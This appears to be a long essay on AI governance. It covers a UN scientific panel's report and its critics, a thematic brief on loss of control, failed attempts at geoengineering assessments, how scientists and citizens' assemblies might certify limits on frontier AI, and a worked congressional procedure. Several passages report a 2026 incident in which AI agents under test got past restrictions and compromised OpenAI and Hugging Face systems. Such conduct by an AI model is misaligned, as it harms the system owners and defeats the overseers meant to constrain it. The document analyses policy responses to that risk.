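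Much of the report concerns who benefits from AI. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models in 2025. The world has more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI for only a small fraction of them. Translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. The panel also found that access to AI brings few benefits where trained staff, reliable data or follow-up services are missing. A programme in India that screened more than 600,000 people for an eye disease worked partly because clinics already existed to treat patients.

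The panel was most careful about uncertainty when it discussed the economy. Employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and output ranged from under 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise under full automation. A closing chapter lists seven areas where the panel could not draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks, and whether existing rules on AI work.

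Readers of the report learn a lot about disagreements between studies but almost nothing about disagreements between members. The report represents a "broad consensus", and members don't have to endorse every point. It includes no minority opinions and no fixed scale of confidence like the climate panel's. Tucker and colleagues consider this a failure to carry out the mandate, which the panel describes as documenting both consensus and disagreement. They are right that it limits the report's use, because a legislator can't tell whether all 40 members think AI could escape human control or 25 do and the rest stayed quiet.

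The co-chairs were less guarded in the press release, which quoted Ressa's view that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high on the present course (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Ressa is entitled to make that judgement about how much risk to accept, but a reader could easily mistake it for a finding of the whole panel.

The report sometimes goes beyond assessment. The sentence "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" is advice to legislators. The report also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for governments, scientists and AI companies to talk, which would benefit the panel's parent organisation. Such passages are few, but they give a hostile government an excuse to treat the rest as advocacy.

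Tucker and colleagues think the panel gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophe, which matches the research interests of some prominent members, and too little to the harms of systems already in use. This seems overstated, given the panel's long passages on languages, children and surveillance, though it did not explain how it ranked its subjects. Their criticism of its sources is stronger, because the panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models, yet many of its claims about capabilities come from developers or organisations close to them. The panel may have had few alternatives, since it can only review existing research.

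In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI, which describes machines that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who design and train them. This omission matters because legislators often copy definitions from international bodies, and it may be hard to hold developers responsible under a law that overlooks them.

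### The September brief on loss of control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The brief concerned an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, without a human directing the individual steps. The panel could not investigate the incident itself, so it relied on the two companies' public disclosures, METR's published investigation and wider research.

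The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people will be able to control more capable agents. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's press release for the brief, Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the capability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. The panel saw the neglect of basic security as the immediate lesson, but it was more worried that current training methods can give agents goals of their own.

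The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might occur, and added that this uncertainty is not evidence of safety. A single figure would have looked more reliable than it was, because there are no past catastrophes to calculate it from. But a legislature that must set a limit on risk needs some estimate, and the panel's members could have published the range of their own estimates.

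The brief sets out options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, without recommending any of them. It also notes that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern, which is a reason for international cooperation even for those who don't trust the UN. The format worked well here because the panel published the brief about two months after the incident, when Congress and other legislatures were already debating AI. The next annual report would have come too late.

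### Has anyone acted on its findings?

The panel presented the July report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes speeches by Guterres and others and reports calls for cooperation, human rights protections and a narrower digital divide. Participants could not adopt binding rules, because the resolution set up the Dialogue for discussion, with a co-chairs' summary as its main product.

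Apparently, no government or parliament had changed a law or policy because of the report or the brief by early December 2026. But five months is a short time, and the panel may have more effect on officials in countries without their own experts, where nobody is likely to announce that effect. The panel's next annual report will go to the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. That meeting will be a better test, because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on priorities for international AI governance. Researchers could compare governments' positions before the panel reports with the text they agree on afterwards.

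### The International AI Safety Report

People can easily confuse the UN panel with the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review by Bengio and colleagues, because Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. According to the UK government, the report grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley in England. It concentrates on the capabilities and risks of advanced general-purpose AI. The UN panel must also cover the benefits of AI and its effects on development, and it answers to a body in which every country has a seat.

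Governments also have less input into the UN panel's findings than into the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. Under the safety report's procedures, a limited group of governments nominates people to comment on drafts, though these people only advise the chair. The UN panel has a mandate from a much larger group of governments, but its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", so those governments see the text only when it is finished.

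The overlap can save the panel from repeating the same review. But the panel's July report repeatedly cites the safety report, including on the evidence dilemma, so agreement between the two gives a legislature less evidence than two independent opinions would.

### When states refuse to ask: solar geoengineering

Governments do not always want a scientific panel, even one with no power to make decisions. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. It might reduce warming quickly, but it could alter rainfall in countries that never agreed to it, and stopping suddenly could cause rapid warming.

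At the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in March 2019, Switzerland and several other countries proposed that the UN's environment programme assess geoengineering, including ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed this and preferred to leave the subject to the climate panel. Other governments wanted the text to be more cautious about the technologies. Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

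Switzerland tried again in early 2024 with a narrower plan for an expert group on solar geoengineering. This time much of the resistance came from African countries and others that feared a study would make the technology respectable, and wanted governments to commit not to use it. Negotiators reduced the plan to little more than a collection of existing research but still could not agree, and Switzerland withdrew it too.

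The fear had some basis, because an official assessment can make an idea look like a normal policy option, and money for research may follow. But refusing an assessment did not stop the research, and it left governments more dependent on whatever scientists and private companies chose to study. The environment programme had in any case published a review by independent experts in 2023, but the refusals prevented one that governments would have requested together and had some obligation to discuss.

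AI was an easier subject because more than a billion people already used it, so nobody could claim that studying it would bring it into existence. The voting rules also mattered. The Environment Assembly normally decides by consensus, which lets a few countries stop a proposal. The General Assembly can decide by majority, so it could appoint the AI panel despite the American objection in February 2026, which would have blocked the appointment under a consensus rule. The same majority could protect the panel when its terms of reference come up for review in 2027, but it cannot make the United States take the panel's reports into account.

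## Could a council decide when more powerful AI may be built?

The UN's scientific panel is allowed to describe the risks of more powerful AI, but not to tell anyone whether to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a ban on developing superintelligence in its Statement on Superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in", according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time.

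The statement is only one sentence long, so it understandably doesn't include a procedure. But a law based on it would have to specify who decides whether each condition holds, and that choice could matter as much as the evidence.

### Who would certify the two conditions?

Suppose that a company applies to build a superintelligent system, and a regulator asks 1,200 scientists whether the company can do it safely and controllably. They answer as follows:

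| Group | Scientists | Answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers outside the companies | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Other AI researchers outside the companies | 600 | 420 (70%) |
| Scientists at AI companies | 400 | 340 (85%) |

Suppose also that the law defines broad consensus as two-thirds. If the regulator counts everybody, 820 of the 1,200 scientists (68 per cent) say yes and the company passes. If it leaves out company scientists because they have money at stake, 480 of 800 (60 per cent) say yes and the company fails. Among safety researchers alone, it fails badly. The verdict depends on whom the regulator counts, and the regulator could defend any of these pools. Company scientists know the system best, while safety researchers have spent the most time studying how it could go wrong, though some chose the field because they were already worried.

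The burden of proof matters just as much. Under the statement's rule, a third of the scientists can keep the ban in place. If the law instead allowed construction unless two-thirds of scientists thought it unsafe, the company could go ahead if either of the larger pools were polled, and only a poll of the safety researchers would stop it. Supporters of the statement can argue that their rule is justified because a catastrophe, unlike a ban, cannot be reversed. But scientists cannot tell from the facts alone how much risk is acceptable, so a regulator would learn more by asking each of them for a probability than for a yes or no.

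A company that was denied a certificate would want to appeal, and so would citizens who thought the regulator had let a company pass too easily. A court could check whether the regulator had excluded qualified people or withheld evidence. It should not decide whether the system was safe, because judges know no more about that than legislators do. The law would also have to stop the company from starting work during an appeal, or the company might finish before the court ruled. A consensus about one system would be little evidence about the next, so each certificate should cover a single system.

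Public buy-in raises similar questions. Suppose that 40 per cent of Americans and 65 per cent of everyone else support building the system. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so worldwide support is:

0.04 × 40 + 0.96 × 65 = 64 per cent

With a threshold of 60 per cent, the world has consented and the country where the company is based has not.

Existing polls suggest that public buy-in does not exist now, but they do not show what people would accept once a panel had judged a particular system safe. A comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cites a poll in which 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until somebody proves it safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre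 construction while safeguards are put in place, though some of them may just not want a data centre nearby. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a third poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast.

### A witness that rivals could believe

Even a well-designed certificate would not restrain a company or country that expected its rivals to ignore it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, explain that this is not enough because companies race against each other, and so do the United States and China. American companies and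 officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a parable from Rousseau. Several hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that another will. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

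Some invented payoffs to one company show how the argument works:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. The company should therefore slow down if q is above one half. A world government doesn't have to force it to slow down if it has good reason to believe that its rival will do the same.

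This reassurance becomes harder to provide as the number of rivals grows. If a company has five rivals, and each has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all of them do is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. With ten rivals, the chance falls to 35 per cent, and the company should race.

The argument also depends on the 3 in the table, which is the value of racing while the rival slows down. If that value were 5, racing would be worth 1 + 4q, which is always more than the 4q from slowing down. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would make slowing down the better choice. Landemore and Tang think that a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. A government that considers catastrophe unlikely and expects the winner to dominate the world for decades would disagree. Reassuring it that the rival will slow down could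 work only if it first changed its mind about the danger or faced a penalty for racing.

Landemore and Tang say that reassurance requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators can be that witness, because AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply. They propose a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

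Ordinary citizens might not make good witnesses. They could not detect a hidden training run, so they would have to repeat what technical inspectors told them. Chinese officials might doubt that an assembly organised by Western academics was neutral, and American officials might doubt that its Chinese members could speak freely. Arms control has usually worked differently. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's sites, so neither side had to trust a third party.

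An assembly could be more useful in setting the thresholds. If it chose them in public, a rival would have less reason to suspect that a company and its evaluators had agreed on a lenient standard. A plan that Anthropic published earlier in 2026 would also address part of this suspicion. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies, and a rating and assignment system would prevent a company from seeking out the most lenient evaluator.

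### Landemore's three tiers

A month before the essay with Tang, Landemore set out a broader plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She, Andrew Sorota and Tang had already argued for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI in the 2023 essay *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. By August 2026 she feared there was too little time to begin with in-person meetings, so the new plan starts with the fastest method and adds slower ones.

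The process would begin with a worldwide consultation in which AI companies' chatbots would ask users what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users by June 2026, and Google's and Meta's assistants had around a billion each. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" for AI, with separate results for each region so that an average would not hide differences between them.

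People would then discuss the draft online in real time, with AI systems as facilitators. They could replace recommendations and give their own reasons. Finally, countries would hold assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

Landemore acknowledges several weaknesses. The chatbots' users may not represent humanity, which would limit the draft's legitimacy, though she points out that many respected constitutions began by excluding women. The models are not neutral either. She cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 leading models with a survey of 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and less diverse than the world's. It would also be hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into one text. Several models debating each other would leave a better record,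 but a few companies would still control them all.

She adds that no court could enforce the result. She expects it to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners cite but many signatories violate daily. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 2 for racing would reduce the payoff for racing while the rival slows down from 5 to 3, which is enough to make slowing down worthwhile if the rival is likely to slow down too. But the countries that control the chips, including the United States, would have to impose the penalties.

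Companies have already tried small versions of the plan. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans for principles to guide a model. A model trained on those principles was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment in virtual reality. Landemore, who advised a similar programme at OpenAI, complains that it fell far short of what the company could have supported. A small internal team at Anthropic again wrote the new set of principles that the company published for its model Claude in January 2026.

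These trials show that companies can collect opinions on a large scale, but not that a company will accept an answer that costs it money. The plan would also produce general principles, and a legislature could agree with all of them and still not know whether to allow a particular model.

### Earlier attempts at a global assembly

The closest precedent is the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online in late 2021. Its organisers chose 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups recruited candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world in sex, age, education and other traits. They deliberated with interpreters for 68 hours over about eleven weeks and received $600 each. These payments totalled $60,000, probably a small part of the full cost, because the process needed staff and translation across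 dozens of countries.

Members presented a declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow, and Guterres praised the assembly. But negotiators did not have to consider the declaration, and there is little sign that it changed what any government agreed to. The assembly lacked almost everything that seemed to help the French climate convention, including a head of state who had promised to act.

Its size was also a problem. If 100 seats are allocated by population, China and India get about 18 each and the United States gets four. The US government would hardly feel bound by an assembly with only four Americans. A sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a vote of 55 to 45 might have gone the other way with a different sample. An assembly of 1,000 would reduce the margin to about three points but cost far more.

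Supporters have tried to make the assembly permanent. In early 2024 Landemore described plans to launch a standing global assembly at a UN summit that September. A year later, *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) described an institution that was still being developed and would focus first on climate and the COP30 summit in Brazil. Wilson helped found the 2021 assembly, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of its prospects.

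In 2020 the political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues made a proposal closer to the problem of AI, arguing in *Science* for a global assembly on genome editing. It would have had at least 100 members, none with a professional or campaigning interest in the subject, and national juries would have met alongside it. A jury met in Australia in 2021, but there is no sign that the global assembly ever has. Like AI, genome editing in one country can affect others, because heritable changes can spread, but this did not persuade governments to pay for a global assembly.

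The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign with about thirty supporting organisations, is trying to attach public deliberation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It published a white paper around the Dialogue's first meeting in July 2026, and later that month it recommended changes for the next meeting. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The white paper's summary, in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that decisions about AI will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people they affect help shape them.

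Community assemblies are a cheap way to reach people whom a global lottery would miss. Connected by Data now runs the campaign's secretariat, and its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) had listed a similar option, in which local groups follow a common framework and a global report combines their findings. But local organisers would decide whom to invite, and whoever wrote the global report would have a great deal of discretion. The campaign also seeks a place in a dialogue that cannot adopt binding rules. It might bring citizens' concerns to diplomats, but even if it succeeded, citizens would have no say over any particular model.

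### Which tasks suit citizens?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), separates four tasks that people often group together as AI governance. It judges assemblies well suited to two of them and gives them a limited part in a third:

| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Decide what society values and how much risk it will bear | Citizens' assembly |
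| Work out what happened in a technical incident | Specialists |
| Respond to an emergency | Officials, within limits that an assembly has helped to set beforehand |
| Judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately | Citizens' assembly |

The summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face fits this division fairly well. Only people who could read the logs could work out how the agents had got past their restrictions. If a similar attack were still under way, nobody would want to delay disconnecting the servers until citizens had been chosen by lottery. But citizens could decide in advance when an official may shut down a service that hospitals depend on, and later judge whether the official had respected that limit.

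Later review is harder than it looks in the table. Members would need specialists to tell them what the officials could have known at the time, and an assembly that had set the limits might be reluctant to admit that they were bad. A newly drawn assembly should therefore do the review, while courts decide whether anyone broke the law.

Deciding whether to lift a limit on AI combines several of these tasks. It requires a forecast from specialists and a judgement about risk, which an assembly could recommend. An ethics council could test the arguments on either side. Neither specialists nor an assembly can make the final, binding decision. The Advisory Board in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would cover only the technical part.

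### Is there enough time?

Assemblies usually take months, and AI companies do not want to wait that long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to help develop the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

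The 2021 Global Assembly deliberated for eleven weeks, which would take up almost all of a 90-day wait even if the members had already been chosen. National assemblies can be faster, but recruitment alone may take a couple of months. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes saving time by having separate juries consider safety, the economy, rights and global questions in parallel, with another jury to resolve conflicts. This might work for a long list of policies, but it could do harm when the decision is about a single model, because a jury that heard only about safety would not have to weigh the benefits it was giving up.

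Taiwan has shown that citizens can work quickly. In 2024 its government sent 200,000 text messages asking what to do about fraudulent advertisements that used AI to impersonate celebrities. It chose 447 volunteers by lot, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The members backed measures such as holding platforms liable for losses, and a law followed. Tang, then a minister, describes online groups of ten whose only rule was that each group had to find something all its members could live with. The rule kept the most drastic proposals from reaching the other groups. That probably helped with advertisements, but with frontier AI it might have eliminated both a complete ban and the removal of all limits before most members had heard either.

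Even Taiwan's members were discussing a fraud they could easily understand. For AI, it would be better to settle the moral question in advance. An assembly could recommend an acceptable level of risk once a year, and specialists could check whether each new model's risk is within it. A level of risk should also go out of date more slowly than a limit on computing power, because it does not depend on how companies train their models.

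### Secrets, capture and refusal

Companies and governments would have good reasons to keep some evidence from an assembly. Details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon are dangerous, and a company's training methods are valuable to competitors and spies. An assembly can set a level of risk without these details, but it needs confidence in the people who have seen them. Truman's secret debate over the hydrogen bomb did little to create such confidence. Specialists with different views should therefore have the same access to the evidence, and should publish how far their estimates differ even when they cannot publish every reason.

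A more serious danger is that AI companies could capture the council. A lottery prevents a company from choosing the members, but the company could still pay for the process, supply the speakers or run the software that summarises the discussion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that ideas about lotteries and deliberation have already inspired AI companies to fund research on AI and democracy. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* considers the companies' experiments promising but constrained, and warns that the companies hold the technical knowledge needed to oversee them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race.

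Public funding would reduce this danger. It could come from a compulsory levy on AI companies, as long as the companies had no say in how the organisers spent the money. But a legislature would need longer to obtain technical knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a plan by OpenAI, found that most of the necessary measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors did not yet exist. Until they do, even an independent assembly would have to rely heavily on what companies chose to reveal.

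States can also ignore the result. The United States voted against the UN's choice of panel even though the panel has no powers, so it is unlikely to obey a global assembly that would slow American companies. Landemore replies that a shared standard gives other countries something to organise around, which is better than nothing. That may be true of smaller countries, but a slowdown would achieve little without the United States and China. According to Amodei, the two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A national assembly would avoid part of the difficulty, since the country's legislature could act on the assembly's advice without a treaty.

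Some people oppose any slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that a regulator would leave models in long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China, as Fortune reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Amodei himself considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Others think only a halt would be enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

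No procedure will satisfy everyone in this debate, but the disagreement is partly about values, and citizens can help with that part. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Austin replies that most people would refuse this trade if asked. An assembly could ask its members after they had heard both sides. For the process to be fair, the organisers would have to include no limit and a permanent ban among the options.

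### One decision, step by step

Suppose Congress has passed a law barring companies from using a new frontier model to help develop its successor until Congress votes to allow it for that model. This resembles Amodei's waiting period, except that it ends with a vote instead of on a set date. Scientists, citizens and legislators could share the decision as follows.

In January, before any company has applied, a citizens' assembly of 150 residents spends several weekends on the acceptable level of risk. Members hear from people who want faster development and from people who want none. Each then writes down the highest chance of catastrophe they would accept from one such decision:

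| Highest acceptable chance | Members |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| 0.1 per cent | 50 |
| 0.5 per cent | 40 |
| 1 per cent | 30 |

In the assembly, 120 members would accept a level of 0.1 per cent, but only 70 would accept 0.5 per cent. The assembly therefore recommends 0.1 per cent, the highest level on the list that a majority accepts. Congress debates the figure and adopts it, though it could have chosen another. Congress votes before it knows which company will apply, so its members cannot easily adjust the level to suit a favoured firm.

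In June a company finishes a model and applies. An office draws 15 specialists by lot from a public list: five safety researchers, five other AI researchers and five experts in computer security or other dangerous technologies. None may work for an AI company or own shares in one. The company's scientists can give evidence and correct mistakes but have no vote. The panel has 45 days and the same access as the company's employees. Its members write down their estimates before and after they talk to each other, and publish both sets. The model legally counts as within the limit if at least 12 of the 15 final estimates are below 0.1 per cent.

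Suppose nine members estimate a chance below 0.1 per cent, four put it between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and two put it higher. The model fails the test. The assembly meets again for a weekend to consider the estimates and the benefits of this model. Its members learn that the model could speed up work on a vaccine during an epidemic, and vote 90 to 60 to lift the limit anyway.

The scientists' test and the citizens now point in different directions, so the law needs a rule for each combination:

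| | Assembly supports lifting | Assembly opposes lifting |
|---|---|---|
| At least 12 estimates below the level | Congress votes once, by day 90 | Congress votes twice, 60 days apart, and publishes its reasons |
| Fewer than 12 below the level | Congress votes twice, 60 days apart, with more tests in between | The limit stays for six months, unless the company brings important new evidence |

In this case Congress votes by day 90 and again by day 150, and the limit stays if either vote fails. The extra 60 days could delay the vaccine, but they also give the panel time to find out why six of its members were worried. Requiring a two-thirds majority may not be safer, because a chamber determined to remove that requirement could do so by changing its own rules with a simple majority. The law should also guarantee that the votes take place, as Congress has done for some trade agreements, or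 party leaders could keep the limit by never scheduling them. Lifting the limit takes a law, so the president would have to sign it or Congress would have to override a veto.

Anyone could ask a court to check whether the office ran the lottery properly, whether a panel member had hidden an interest and whether the company had withheld evidence. The limit would remain in force until the court ruled.

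The 0.1 per cent figure is the weakest part of this design. Nobody has enough experience of such catastrophes to tell a good estimate of 0.05 per cent from a bad one, and four panel members who wanted to stop the model could write down an estimate above 0.1 per cent. Congress could ask each candidate for the list to forecast smaller events, such as the number of serious AI incidents in the next three months, and exclude those who did badly. This would remove some poor forecasters, although skill at forecasting frequent events may not carry over to something that has never happened.

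The law would also bind only companies within reach of American courts. To reassure members who fear being left behind, Congress could let the limit lapse if inspectors confirmed that a foreign company had gone ahead without one. But a foreign rival could then end the American limit by breaking its own, and an American company that wanted to race would have a strong incentive to report that a foreign company had already done so.
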